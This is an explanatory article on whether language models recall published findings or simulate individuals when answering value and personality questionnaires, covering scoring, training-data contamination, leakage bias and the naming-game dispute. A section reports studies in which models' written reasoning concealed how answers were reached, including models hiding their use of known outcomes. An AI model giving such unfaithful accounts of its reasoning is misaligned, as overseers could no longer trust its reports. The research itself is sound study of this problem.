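# Do language models recall social science findings or simulate people when they answer value questionnaires?

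## What do value tests ask of a model, and what could lie behind its answers?

A value test is a questionnaire on values, culture, morals or personality that researchers give to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Social scientists wrote these questionnaires for people and published most of them, along with many of the answers. Some researchers use them to find out which way a model itself leans. Others instruct the model to answer as somebody else, such as a Saudi engineer or a retired teacher in Ohio, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. The model's training text may include the questions, the scoring rules and the results. An answer that agrees with human data can therefore come from memory of a published finding, from general notions about a group, or from something closer to working out what the described person would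 say.

### Five questionnaires and their scoring

The World Values Survey is the largest of the surveys behind these tests. It has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries, and researchers download its data more than 800,000 times a year, according to King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023). In the 2017 to 2022 wave, interviewers asked people how far they trust various groups, including people they meet for the first time. Survey researchers call each such question or statement an item. Respondents choose one of four answers: completely, somewhat, not very much or not at all. Analysts often calculate a country's figure by adding the shares who chose "completely" and "somewhat". King's College London used this method and got 52% for the United Kingdom, 34% for Germany and 13% for China.

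Personality inventories take more arithmetic to score because they measure each trait with several items. A Big Five inventory describes people by their extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2-Short Form (BFI-2-S)*, a page in a University of California collection of survey measures, reproduces a 30-item version. People rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) whether they are outgoing, for example, or tend to be quiet. Both items measure extraversion, but "quiet" is reverse-scored because agreeing with it indicates low extraversion, so the analyst subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. This keeps a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for a personality trait, since someone who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 for "outgoing" and 1 for "quiet", which average to the midpoint, 3.

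The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire is less direct. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate, on a six-point scale, how much each person resembles them. One portrait, of somebody who wants to be rich and own expensive things, counts towards the value "power". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges the values in a circle, with compatible aims side by side and conflicting ones, such as power and concern for other people's welfare, on opposite sides. Some respondents give every portrait a high rating, so analysts centre the scores by subtracting each person's average over all items from their score for each value. In the German results of the 2012 European Social Survey, published by the social-science institute GESIS, power scores about 3.2 out of 6 and benevolence 5.2, while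 the average over all 21 portraits is 4.3. After centring, power scores roughly −1.1 and benevolence +0.9.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of organisations, built his well-known country scores on surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. The current form of his instrument, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 items on work and private life and six on the respondent's background. In one of them people estimate how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. This item feeds into "power distance", the degree to which less powerful people expect and accept that power is unequal. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the formula:

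PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m20 is a country's mean answer to the item about fearful subordinates. The other three are its mean answers to the items on being consulted by one's boss (m07), having a boss one can respect (m02) and avoiding structures in which people have two bosses (m23). C is a constant that shifts every country's score by the same amount. The minus signs reverse-score the items they precede. The formula uses only national means, so an individual has no power distance score.

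Hofstede's published scores are also a problematic standard for judging a model. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) recalculated three of the six dimensions using answers from 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. Their country scores correlated with the published ones at only 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Hofstede had warned in 2013 that studies of new populations cannot be expected to reproduce his country scores, though they usually reproduce the differences between countries. His warning does not fully explain the low correlations, because a correlation ignores any shift common to all countries and reflects only the differences between them. A model that closely reproduced Hofstede's scores would match them better than the people in this study did.

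The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers moral concerns, or foundations, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In its second version, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them. One statement is, roughly, that caring for people who have suffered is a virtue. The score for each foundation is the average of its six items, whereas the 2008 version used sums from 0 to 30. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave the second version to models in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*.

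### The statistics in later comparisons

The German answers to the question about trusting strangers can illustrate the measures researchers use to compare models with people. IHSN's open catalogue page, *World Values Survey* (2023), lists 6 Germans who completely trust people they meet for the first time, 514 who trust them somewhat, 722 who do not trust them very much and 238 who do not trust them at all.

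The mean is the sum of all answers divided by their number, here 2.81 if the options are scored 1 to 4. The variance measures how much people differ. It is the average squared distance of the answers from the mean, here 0.49. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.70. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by their shared standard deviation, so a difference of 0.35 on this item would give a d of 0.5. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of two lists matches, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low.

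A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose it estimates that 60% of Swedes, 55% of Britons, 50% of Germans and 45% of Chinese people trust strangers. The actual survey figures are 74%, 52%, 34% and 13%. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error is 16 percentage points.

### Measuring the model, or having it answer for others

Masoud and colleagues gave Hofstede's questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard in both of the ways that researchers use value tests. First they asked each model the questions without giving it a role, in English, Arabic, Chinese and Slovak. Then they told it to act like a person from the United States, Saudi Arabia, China or Slovakia. They ran the questionnaire 30 times for each model, which gives the means that the formula needs, although the answers came from one program rather than 30 people. The background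 questions had no sensible answer when the model had no role, so Masoud and colleagues assumed that a model answering in English was American.

The direct use of a value questionnaire is to measure the model itself. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of this work, defines what such a score means as a regular pattern in the model's output, and makes no claim about an inner state. Even under this definition, the pattern has to be the model's own habit and not a recitation of how one is supposed to fill in the questionnaire. Researchers have separately measured how well models know the questionnaires.

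For the other use, researchers write a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to answer as. The model then becomes a synthetic respondent, and many such respondents form a synthetic sample. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the idea prominent in *Out of One, Many*. For each of many real participants in American surveys, they turned age, sex, race, party and other details into a short first-person backstory. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue the text, for instance with the candidate this person voted for, and could then compare the model's answers with the participants' own. They called the method silicon sampling, and synthetic samples are still commonly called silicon samples.

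Persona prompts have since become more varied. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tried several on GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and four open models, with 300 runs per prompt type on Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. One prompt gave only a title and surname, another gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby, and a third gave a short character sketch that the model had written itself. A fourth, the "value anchor", told the model to answer as a person who cares about something specific, such as obeying all rules and laws. Without a persona, the models did not reproduce the human pattern in which some values rise and fall together. They came closest to it with the value anchor.

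That result needs careful reading because the value anchor already contains part of the answer. A model that has learned Schwartz's circle, or which attitudes generally go together, can infer the rest. The same problem affects the 93,312 profiles that Greco and colleagues generated from ten cultural traits, including happiness and trust in other people. They placed the profiles on a well-known map of world cultures, whose coordinates depend on ten survey questions, some of which also cover happiness and trust. Those two traits dominated the pattern. When a profile already states how trusting somebody is, the model's answer about trust mostly shows that it can follow instructions.

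### How findings get into the training data

Developers train a language model in two phases, as Ye and colleagues describe. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text from books, articles and websites. In post-training, developers use a smaller set of examples and human feedback to adapt the model to follow instructions. Researchers call it contamination when a test's items appear in any of this text. For value tests, the term also has to cover scoring rules and results, because a model would need these to give the "right" answer for a group.

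These questionnaires are all easy to find. Copies of the World Values Survey questionnaire and of Hofstede's module are posted on university course sites in Ukraine and the Czech Republic. Schwartz offers his newest questionnaire in 45 language versions. A Czech page, OUSHI's *Big Five Inventory*, includes the scoring key with the reversed items marked. The self-scoring sheet by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, gives the scoring, the averages of politically moderate Americans (20.2 for care, 12.6 for purity) and the typical difference between liberals and conservatives on one page. A model that had learned this sheet could answer the test passably as an American conservative without knowing anything else about conservatives.

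Survey results are also republished in many places. The survey's figures on trust in strangers appear in the King's College London report, in the catalogue page with the German counts, and on Our World in Data, a site that turns public statistics into charts. Textbooks and journal articles repeat the famous results. Gerlach and Eriksson counted thousands of publications citing Hofstede's books every year. Raw survey files are public too, with one row of code numbers per respondent. They are probably the hardest source for a model to learn from, because it would have to connect each number with a separate codebook, whereas a sentence in a textbook names the country, the question and the result together. None of this proves that a particular page was in a particular model's training data, which developers rarely disclose.

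The training cutoff, the date after which texts are absent from a model's training data, limits what the model can recall. Interviewers collected the British answers on trust between March and September 2022, so a model with a cutoff in 2021 cannot have read them. One comparison by Argyle and colleagues had a similar safeguard, because Americans voted in November 2020, months after OpenAI had released GPT-3. But attitudes tend to change slowly. In Great Britain, the share who trusted people they met for the first time rose from 46% in 2005 to 53% in 2022, so a model that repeated the old figure would miss the new one by seven points. A model that can search the web while it answers can also find texts published after its cutoff.

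### Three routes to the same answer

Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as a 52-year-old nurse from Leipzig and asks how much she trusts people she meets for the first time. The model picks "not very much".

The model may have given a recalled finding, an answer that rests on a published result about the group. In the German data, "not very much" is the most common reply, given by 722 of 1,528 respondents. A model that retained this from a table or an article needs only the word "Leipzig" to use it, and no other detail about the nurse.

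Alternatively, the model may never have seen the table in training, or may have retained nothing from it, and relied on group-level inference. Its training text contains many remarks about Germans being reserved with strangers, and about East Germans learning to be careful under a state with many informers. Whether fair or clichéd, these remarks suggest the answer "not very much", and they would also help with questions that no survey has asked.

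In person-level simulation, the model bases its answer on the woman's own circumstances. If her profile says that a man she let into her flat last winter to read the meter stole her purse, the model would make her wary of strangers. That wariness would also affect her answers to other questions, such as whether she would lend money to a new colleague. Without the theft in her profile, she might well answer "somewhat", as 514 of her compatriots did.

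The three can mix within one reply, and a model given a long profile may still rely on recall. King's College London breaks the British results down by generation and region. It reports that 66% of Baby Boomers trust people they meet for the first time, compared with 42% of Generation Z, and 65% of people in the South West of England do, compared with 47% in the North West. A model could recall the figures for a Cornish pensioner's generation and region almost as easily as those for the average Briton.

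Recalling findings and simulating respondents sometimes lead to different answers. In China, 64% say that most people can be trusted, the second-highest share among 24 countries, yet only 13% trust people they meet for the first time. If a model remembered China as a high-trust country and answered the question about strangers accordingly, it would be badly wrong, and the error would show where the answer came from. Correct answers to both questions are harder to interpret. The model could understand whom Chinese respondents have in mind when they think of "most people", but it could also have recalled both figures, which appear in the same public report.

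## When does agreement with human data show simulation rather than recall?

Agreement with human data favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. The average answer of a thousand synthetic respondents could match Germany's published 34% through a recalled finding, group-level inference or person-level simulation, so the match alone doesn't show which the model used. Likewise, if a model answering as the nurse from Leipzig picks "not very much", its answer agrees with the German data however the model chose it.

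Very close agreement can be evidence against simulation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model recalling the German result would come within one percentage point of it nine times in ten. A good simulation might come that close only three times in ten, because its simulated respondents are not the people the interviewers happened to reach. A result within one point would then triple the odds that the model was recalling rather than simulating.

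### What leakage does to a score

The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, treat this as a problem of generalisation. A researcher measures a model's average error on some collection of cases and wants to know its error on a wider population of cases. The measured error is a fair guide under a condition they call "no training leakage". In its simplest form, the condition is that the test cases and the training data do not overlap. Their Lemma 1 gives a more exact version. It assumes that the inclusion of one text does not depend on the inclusion of another, and shows that the true expected error equals the measured one plus a bias term, here in slightly simplified notation:

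B = −E[ Σᵣ Dᵣ · ( qᵣ(tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / qᵣ(tᵣ) − 1 ) · ℓ(Yᵣ, m(r)) ]

Each r is one text, such as one question put to one group in a value test. Dᵣ is 1 if the researcher included the text in the test, and tᵣ is 1 if the text was in the training data; otherwise each is 0. Yᵣ is the human result, m(r) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ measures how far apart they are. qᵣ(tᵣ) is the probability of the text's actual training status, and adding "| Dᵣ = 1" makes this probability conditional on the researcher having included the text. Σ sums over all relevant texts, and E averages over the uncertainty about which texts the researcher and the developer collected.

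Suppose half of all relevant questions are in a model's training data, and the model is off by 2 points on these and by 12 on the rest. Its true average error is 7. But the researcher prefers well-known questions, so 80% of those in the test were in the training data, and the measured error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. The large bracket in the formula is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for questions in the training data and 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6 for the others. Per question, B is −(0.5 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 12) = 3, which is the difference between the true and measured errors.

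Ludwig and colleagues liken this to omitted variable bias. Researchers might find that children who take music lessons get better marks and attribute the marks to the lessons, while leaving out parental income. Richer parents tend to pay for both lessons and tutors, so income is related to both the lessons and the marks. In a test of a language model, the omitted variable is whether each question was in the training data. This affects the model's error, and it is related to the researcher's choice of questions because famous surveys attract researchers and also appear widely on the web. The bias disappears if either relation is absent.

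Researchers can break the link by using documents that appeared after a model's developers published its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or confidential documents that no developer could have collected. They can also draw their test cases at random from a complete, known collection, but this meets the condition without ruling out recall. If a model has memorised the entire World Values Survey, its score on fifty randomly drawn questions is an unbiased estimate of its score on the whole survey, with B equal to zero, even though every correct answer is recalled. A score without leakage bias holds for the population from which the researcher sampled, so a researcher who wants to learn about questions that nobody has asked has to sample from those.

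Simulated survey respondents must meet a stricter standard. Ludwig and colleagues treat their use as a measurement problem, in which the model's answers stand in for human ones, so the model's ordinary errors matter as well as leakage. They recommend correcting for those errors with a validation sample of real human answers.

### Two models with the same averages

In an invented example, a survey asks people in two countries how far they trust strangers, from 0 to 10, and the published averages are 6.0 for Northland and 4.0 for Southland. Model A has stored these averages and answers 6 for every Northlander and 4 for every Southlander. Model B reads each person's profile and answers 2 for anyone who has lost money to a swindler and 7 for everyone else. In this example, 20% of Northlanders and 60% of Southlanders have been swindled, so model B's averages are 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0 and 0.4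 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.0, which match the published averages exactly, as model A's do.

Real people in this example follow the same tendency as model B, but they also vary for reasons that aren't in any profile. The models then differ on five further measurements.

| Measurement | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, Northland and Southland | 6.0 and 4.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 |
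| Standard deviation within each country | 2.2 and 2.6 | 0 and 0 | 2.0 and 2.4 |
| Correlation between trust and willingness to lend money, within Northland | 0.7 | none | 1.0 |
| Novel item: leaving a suitcase with a stranger, average in each country | 4.2 and 2.6 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 4.2 and 2.6 |
| New group: Northland's taxi drivers, half of them victims of swindlers | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Later date: Northland after swindlers have caught 40% of people | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

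The spread is the easiest of these to match without simulating people. If model A added random scatter of the right size to its stored averages, it would match the human standard deviations, but in its answers, Northlanders who scored low on trust would be as willing to lend money as other Northlanders. The researcher has to check the correlation between trust and lending within one country. If the two countries were pooled, even model A's answers would be correlated if it had stored the averages for lending too, because Northlanders score higher on both items.

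Model A has no stored figures for the suitcase question, so it uses its figures for trust. It still ranks the countries correctly, but its averages are 1.8 and 1.4 points too high.

A model that relied on group-level inference would do better than model A here. If it associated Northlanders with trust and Southlanders with caution, it could get the suitcase averages right even with no survey result to recall, and clichés about taxi drivers might help it get the next row right too. To distinguish it from model B, the researcher has to compare people within a group and see whether the model gives different answers for Northlanders who differ only in their experience with swindlers.

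A model can react to personal details and still produce people who are too predictable. Model B's trust and lending answers are perfectly correlated because one circumstance decides both. Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a similar problem in real models. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 real Europeans and found that the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the people's own.

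An experiment in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) produced a case similar to Model A. Doudkin built panels of 500 synthetic respondents, each with four demographic attributes, and had them tick the answers that applied to them on three multiple-answer questions from two published surveys. The panels' percentages were off by 12.4 points on average. He then asked the same models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to estimate the population's percentages directly, without simulating respondents. The average error fell to 6.3 points, and the direct estimates were more accurate in all nine comparisons. Panels that gave probabilities instead of ticking boxes had a slightly lower average error than the direct estimates, at 5.3 points, but were less accurate in five of the nine comparisons. Because a model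 can reach this level of agreement without simulating anyone, the agreement alone doesn't show that a panel has simulated people.

Doudkin also calculated previously unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups. Repeating the national percentages for each group gave an error of 7.0 points, lower than the direct question (7.5) or the better of the two kinds of panel (7.7). Three groups are few, but they show how testing against a published national average can hide the problem, because repeating the national figures is the right answer on the national survey. Doudkin's company has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, and his result goes against that interest.

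Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call the two tasks emulation, where the model answers as individuals and the answers are added up into a distribution, and estimation, where it states the distribution directly. They used 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. When the post-trained 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, an open model, estimated the distributions, it put about 19% of the answers in the wrong category. When it answered as individuals, the figure rose to 43%, worse than the 27% from dividing the answers equally among the options. The base version, which had only been pre-trained, got 27% wrong when answering as individuals. A model can evidently estimate a group's opinions fairly well even when the answers it gives as individuals don't match them. Since the training data ran to 2024 or later, the model could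 also have drawn on the published results with either method.

### The naming game

The best-known dispute over recall and simulation concerns a game that models play with each other. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that groups of language models form conventions without anyone directing them. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. The simulation repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent saw only its own last five pairings, and the instructions did not mention a group.

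With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 "population rounds" of many pairings each. The older Llama 2 took longer. Some letters won more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which showed no significant preference in their first choices. A minority that always played another letter could overturn an established convention if it was large enough. Flint Ashery and colleagues compared the results with human experiments but did not present their agents as stand-ins for human participants.

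Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that social scientists have studied such games for decades, so the models may have reproduced the literature. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. GPT-4.1 gave all three answers without using the name "naming game". Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the published behaviour looks the same whether the agents form a convention or act out what they have learned about people in such games. They also argued that the simulation's code made agreement nearly automatic, because after a match an agent's list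 of options shrank to the matching word.

Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the shrinking list is a standard part of the game and explains agreement within a pair, but not across 24 agents. When they asked several models whether the rules described one opponent or a whole population, every response was one opponent. An agent that assumed a single opponent and stuck permanently to its first successful letter would hinder a group-wide convention, because different pairs start with different letters. A script for reaching agreement also wouldn't explain why a minority can overturn a convention, or why groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes switched conventions with no minority present.

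The reply is convincing about the group, because the models could not have read in a textbook which of ten arbitrary letters would win. It is less convincing about the individual agent. In a two-letter version of the original experiment, agents kept a letter after a first success 99.4% of the time, which is the move the models recommended to Barrie and Törnberg. They could have learned that rule from game theory, from stories about cooperation or from the wording of the prompt.

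Later experiments have complicated both positions. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agents also reached a consensus without explicit rewards, so the points in the original prompt are not essential. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a model's preference for a word. Anagnou and Salge (2026) note in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that this work also shows that in groups above a certain size, every run that reaches a consensus ends with the same word. In those groups, preferences acquired in training help determine which word the agents agree on, although no agent needs to recall a study of naming games.

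Agreement with human data is weaker evidence of simulation in value tests than in the naming game. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game with interchangeable options because models could not get the outcome from the literature. They conceded that the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, may be unusable, since most models they tried informally in early 2024 attributed their choices to published research. A question about trust in strangers is more like the ultimatum game, because the expected answer for each country has been published.

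### Is the contrast a false one?

One could object that everything a model produces comes from its training data, so simulation is only a less direct form of recall. People also learn from published research. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that, in coordination games, economics students reach the outcomes that theory predicts more often than other students do, and they call this a human form of data leakage.

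Two answers can both come from training but draw on it in different ways. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and one who has learned long multiplication were both taught at school, but only the second can work out 17 × 23. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in two Cohere models. They estimated how strongly each of five million training documents had influenced the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answers to the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never did. Instead, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many mathematical questions of one type, and these documents often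 demonstrated a method.

Other evidence suggests that memorisation and general reasoning overlap. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised wrong answers and found that the parts of the network involved in memorising largely contained those involved in general problem-solving. Memorisation had apparently been built on top of more general mechanisms. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed weight components associated with memorisation. This damaged factual retrieval, as expected, but also arithmetic, while logical reasoning survived. So arithmetic, one of the tasks on which Ruis and colleagues found signs of a general method, also depends on narrow, specialised structures.

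The objection is therefore right that recall and simulation are not separate mechanisms inside a model, but the distinction can still be meaningful. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) describes several existing definitions of memorisation: word-for-word reproduction, dependence on a particular training example, and failure on questions outside the training data. The last definition suits value tests best because it can be applied without access to a model's weights and matches what survey researchers want to know. They can already look up how many Germans trusted strangers in the last survey. Synthetic samples are more useful for questions, groups and dates without published answers, so a model's accuracy on published answers matters only if it carries over to those cases.

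A model may match human answers when a question is reworded but not when the question is new, or match them on new questions but not for an unfamiliar group. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether agreement would extend as far as new games. They created 883,320 games and compared predictions with people's first moves in a random 1,500 of them. Agents built with instructions from social science theory and human data from a few related games predicted those moves better than standard game theory did. They also predicted better than the same kind of agent without the instructions and data, so the extra accuracy did not come from the underlying model alone. Because the games were new, the agents could not have recalled their results, but the test does not show whether the agents resemble individuals or only typical players.

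### A model's account of its own answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show how they reached the answer. For example, a model might explain that the Leipzig nurse distrusts strangers because one of them stole her purse. A model that simulated the nurse could give that explanation, but so could a model that would have answered "not very much" for any German and found a reason in her profile.

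Experiments on other tasks show that this risk is real. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on questions from its training data with its accuracy on unseen ones as more of its written reasoning is removed. The advantage on the training questions grows with each cut, which suggests that the model had a direct route from question to answer that its reasoning did not show. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting events that were already in their training data, with instructions to answer as if the outcome were unknown. The models with the most training in reasoning wrote explanations with the fewest signs of using the outcome, yet their results differed most from those of models whose training data did not include it.

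A role-played person's stated beliefs are also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found that what people simulated with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 said about trust did not match how they behaved in a game that required it. Similarly, Barrie and Törnberg's questions show that the models could recognise the naming game, but not that they used this knowledge while playing. The concession about the ultimatum game also relies on the models' own explanations, so it has the same weakness.

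Changing a profile gives better evidence of what influenced a model's answers than asking the model for its reasons. If a nurse's profile mentions a theft, for example, a researcher can delete that detail, leave the rest unchanged and ask again. A single answer may change by chance, so this test needs many profiles and repeated runs. If the answers stay the same with and without the theft, it did not influence them, even if the model gave it as a major reason.

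## How well do models know the questionnaires, and what does that do to their own scores?

Deleting the theft from the nurse's profile would show whether a model had used that detail. The model's prior familiarity with the questionnaire could also affect its answers, whether or not it was playing a role, and this test would not measure that familiarity.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, know four questionnaires in English: the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the 40-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which measures narcissism, psychopathy and a manipulative trait called Machiavellianism. Each model did each of five tasks three times.

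### The five tasks

In the first task, the model received only the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and had to write out the item. A separate program turned the original and the reconstruction into two long lists of numbers, a and b, that represent their meaning. Han and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity of the lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ² )

The result is 1 for texts with the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The models averaged 0.31, and GPT-5 reached 0.56. For comparison, Han and colleagues measured how similar each item is to a short definition of the trait or value it is meant to measure, and got an average of 0.32.

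The second task hid the most informative word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". The score is the share of the N items for which the model's word k̂ₙ is the hidden word kₙ:

success rate = (1/N) Σ I(kₙ = k̂ₙ)

I is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average score was 39%, and GPT-5 scored 79%. Nobody knows how often a model that had never seen the items would guess the word, so there is no true chance level. Han and colleagues used the tenth percentile of their 21 models as a rough substitute, which was 16% for BFI-44, 18% for SD-3, 25% for MFQ and 41% for PVQ-40.

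For the third task, the model had to match each item to the trait or value it measures. The score combines precision P (the share of the items assigned to a trait that belong there) with recall R (the share of the trait's own items that the model found), averaged over the D traits:

F1 = (1/D) Σ 2PR / (P + R)

If a model assigns ten items to extraversion, including all eight that belong there, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 1 and its F1 for that trait is 0.89. Random guessing among five traits would give an F1 of about 0.2. The models averaged 0.94, and GPT-5 scored 1.00 after rounding.

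The fourth task was about the scoring key. Given an item, the trait and the answer options, the model had to state how many points each option earns, including on reverse-scored items. The measure is the mean absolute error over N items with R options each, where s is the official score and ŝ the model's:

MAE = (1/(N·R)) Σ Σ | s − ŝ |

Random scores on a K-point scale would be off by an average of (K² − 1)/(3K), which is 1.60 on a five-point scale and 1.94 on a six-point scale. The models' average error was 0.44, and GPT-5's was 0.01.

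Finally, the model had to hit a target. The prompt named an item, a trait and a score, and the model had to choose the answer that produces this score. The error is again the average distance, here between the target t and the score t̂ that the model achieved:

MAE = (1/N) Σ | t − t̂ |

Han and colleagues set the lowest, middle and highest scores as targets. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss these targets by 1.73 points on average. If the target is 1, the five possible answers miss it by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, or 2 on average. A target of 5 gives the same average. If the target is 3, they miss it by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, or 1.2 on average. The mean over the three targets is (2 + 1.2 + 2)/3 = 1.73.

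| Task | Average of 21 models | Reference level | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out an item (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.32, a definition of the trait | 0.56 |
| Filling in the hidden word | 39% | 16% to 41%, the tenth percentile | 79% |
| Matching items to traits (F1) | 0.94 | 0.2 for guessing among five traits | 1.00 |
| Scoring the answer options (error) | 0.44 | 1.60 or 1.94 for guessing | 0.01 |
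| Hitting a target score (error) | 0.45 | 1.73 or 2.17 for guessing | 0.10 |

### Memory or reading comprehension?

Han and colleagues conclude that most models are contaminated with these questionnaires. This is hard to dispute for GPT-5 and the BFI-44. The items GPT-5 reconstructed had a similarity of 0.67 to the originals, about twice that of the definitions, and a second model graded them 5.74 on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-5 also filled in 84% of the hidden words. It could hardly have guessed so many, because dozens of adjectives could follow "I see myself as someone who is".

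The average model's reconstructions are much weaker evidence of memorization. Their similarity to the items was 0.31, no higher than a generic definition would score. A model could reach that level by writing a plausible sentence about personality, without remembering anything about the particular questionnaire.

But a low score on this task doesn't prove that a model is unfamiliar with a questionnaire either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write out at least 93% of the items in every questionnaire, yet it filled in 65% of the hidden words, more than any other model except GPT-5. Some of the similarity scores are also unreliable because Han and colleagues left refusals out of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's nearly perfect 0.95 on the MFQ, for example, is based on about three answers out of 96.

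The task also requires a model to know the order of the items. GPT-5 correctly filled in 88% of the PVQ-40's hidden words, but the grading model gave its reconstructions of that questionnaire only 2.77 out of 6. GPT-5 may know the portraits without knowing their numbers. The hidden words are also easier to guess in the PVQ-40, because its portraits tend to state an aim twice in different words. If "rich" were missing from the portrait of somebody who wants to be rich and own expensive things, a model could guess it from the rest of the sentence. This would explain why even weak models got about 41% of the words right.

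Matching items to traits may not require memory, since anyone who knows what "extraversion" means can see that "is talkative" belongs to it. Han and colleagues had no unpublished items as a control, so they could not separate memory from comprehension. A later experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), partly supplies that control. The researchers rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking when everybody else has run out of things to say. They then asked eight open models whether each item measured a given trait or value. With the rewritten items, the F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for the BFI-44 and from 0.70 to 0.63 for the PVQ-40. Since these items were new, the models must have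 relied on understanding to recognise them, and most of their success on the originals probably came from understanding too.

The scoring task has the same weakness, since the prompt names the trait and tells the model to reverse scores where necessary. A model can then work out the key from what the items mean, for example that quiet people aren't extraverted. Some errors may not reflect a lack of knowledge. Llama 3.1 405B was off by 2.25 points on the BFI-44, which is worse than guessing. A model that numbered every scale backwards would be off by 2.4, so Llama may have got the direction wrong rather than picked numbers at random.

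Han and colleagues' results don't fit well with their suggestion that models hit target scores because they have memorised the items and the scoring key. GPT-5 nano filled in only 34% of the hidden words, fewer than the average model, but it hit targets as precisely as GPT-5 did. Qwen3 235B was off by 0.86 points when it scored the answer options of the BFI-44, yet it hit every target on that questionnaire. On the PVQ-40, GPT-4o scored the answer options almost perfectly (an error of 0.07) but had a large error on targets (0.86). General skill at following instructions could explain the good results at least as well as memory does.

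Hitting a target on request shows only that a model can do it. A person who can answer like an extravert when told to may still fill in the questionnaire honestly when not told to. Also, none of the five tasks tested whether the models remember survey results, as opposed to items and scoring rules.

### Answering to make a good impression

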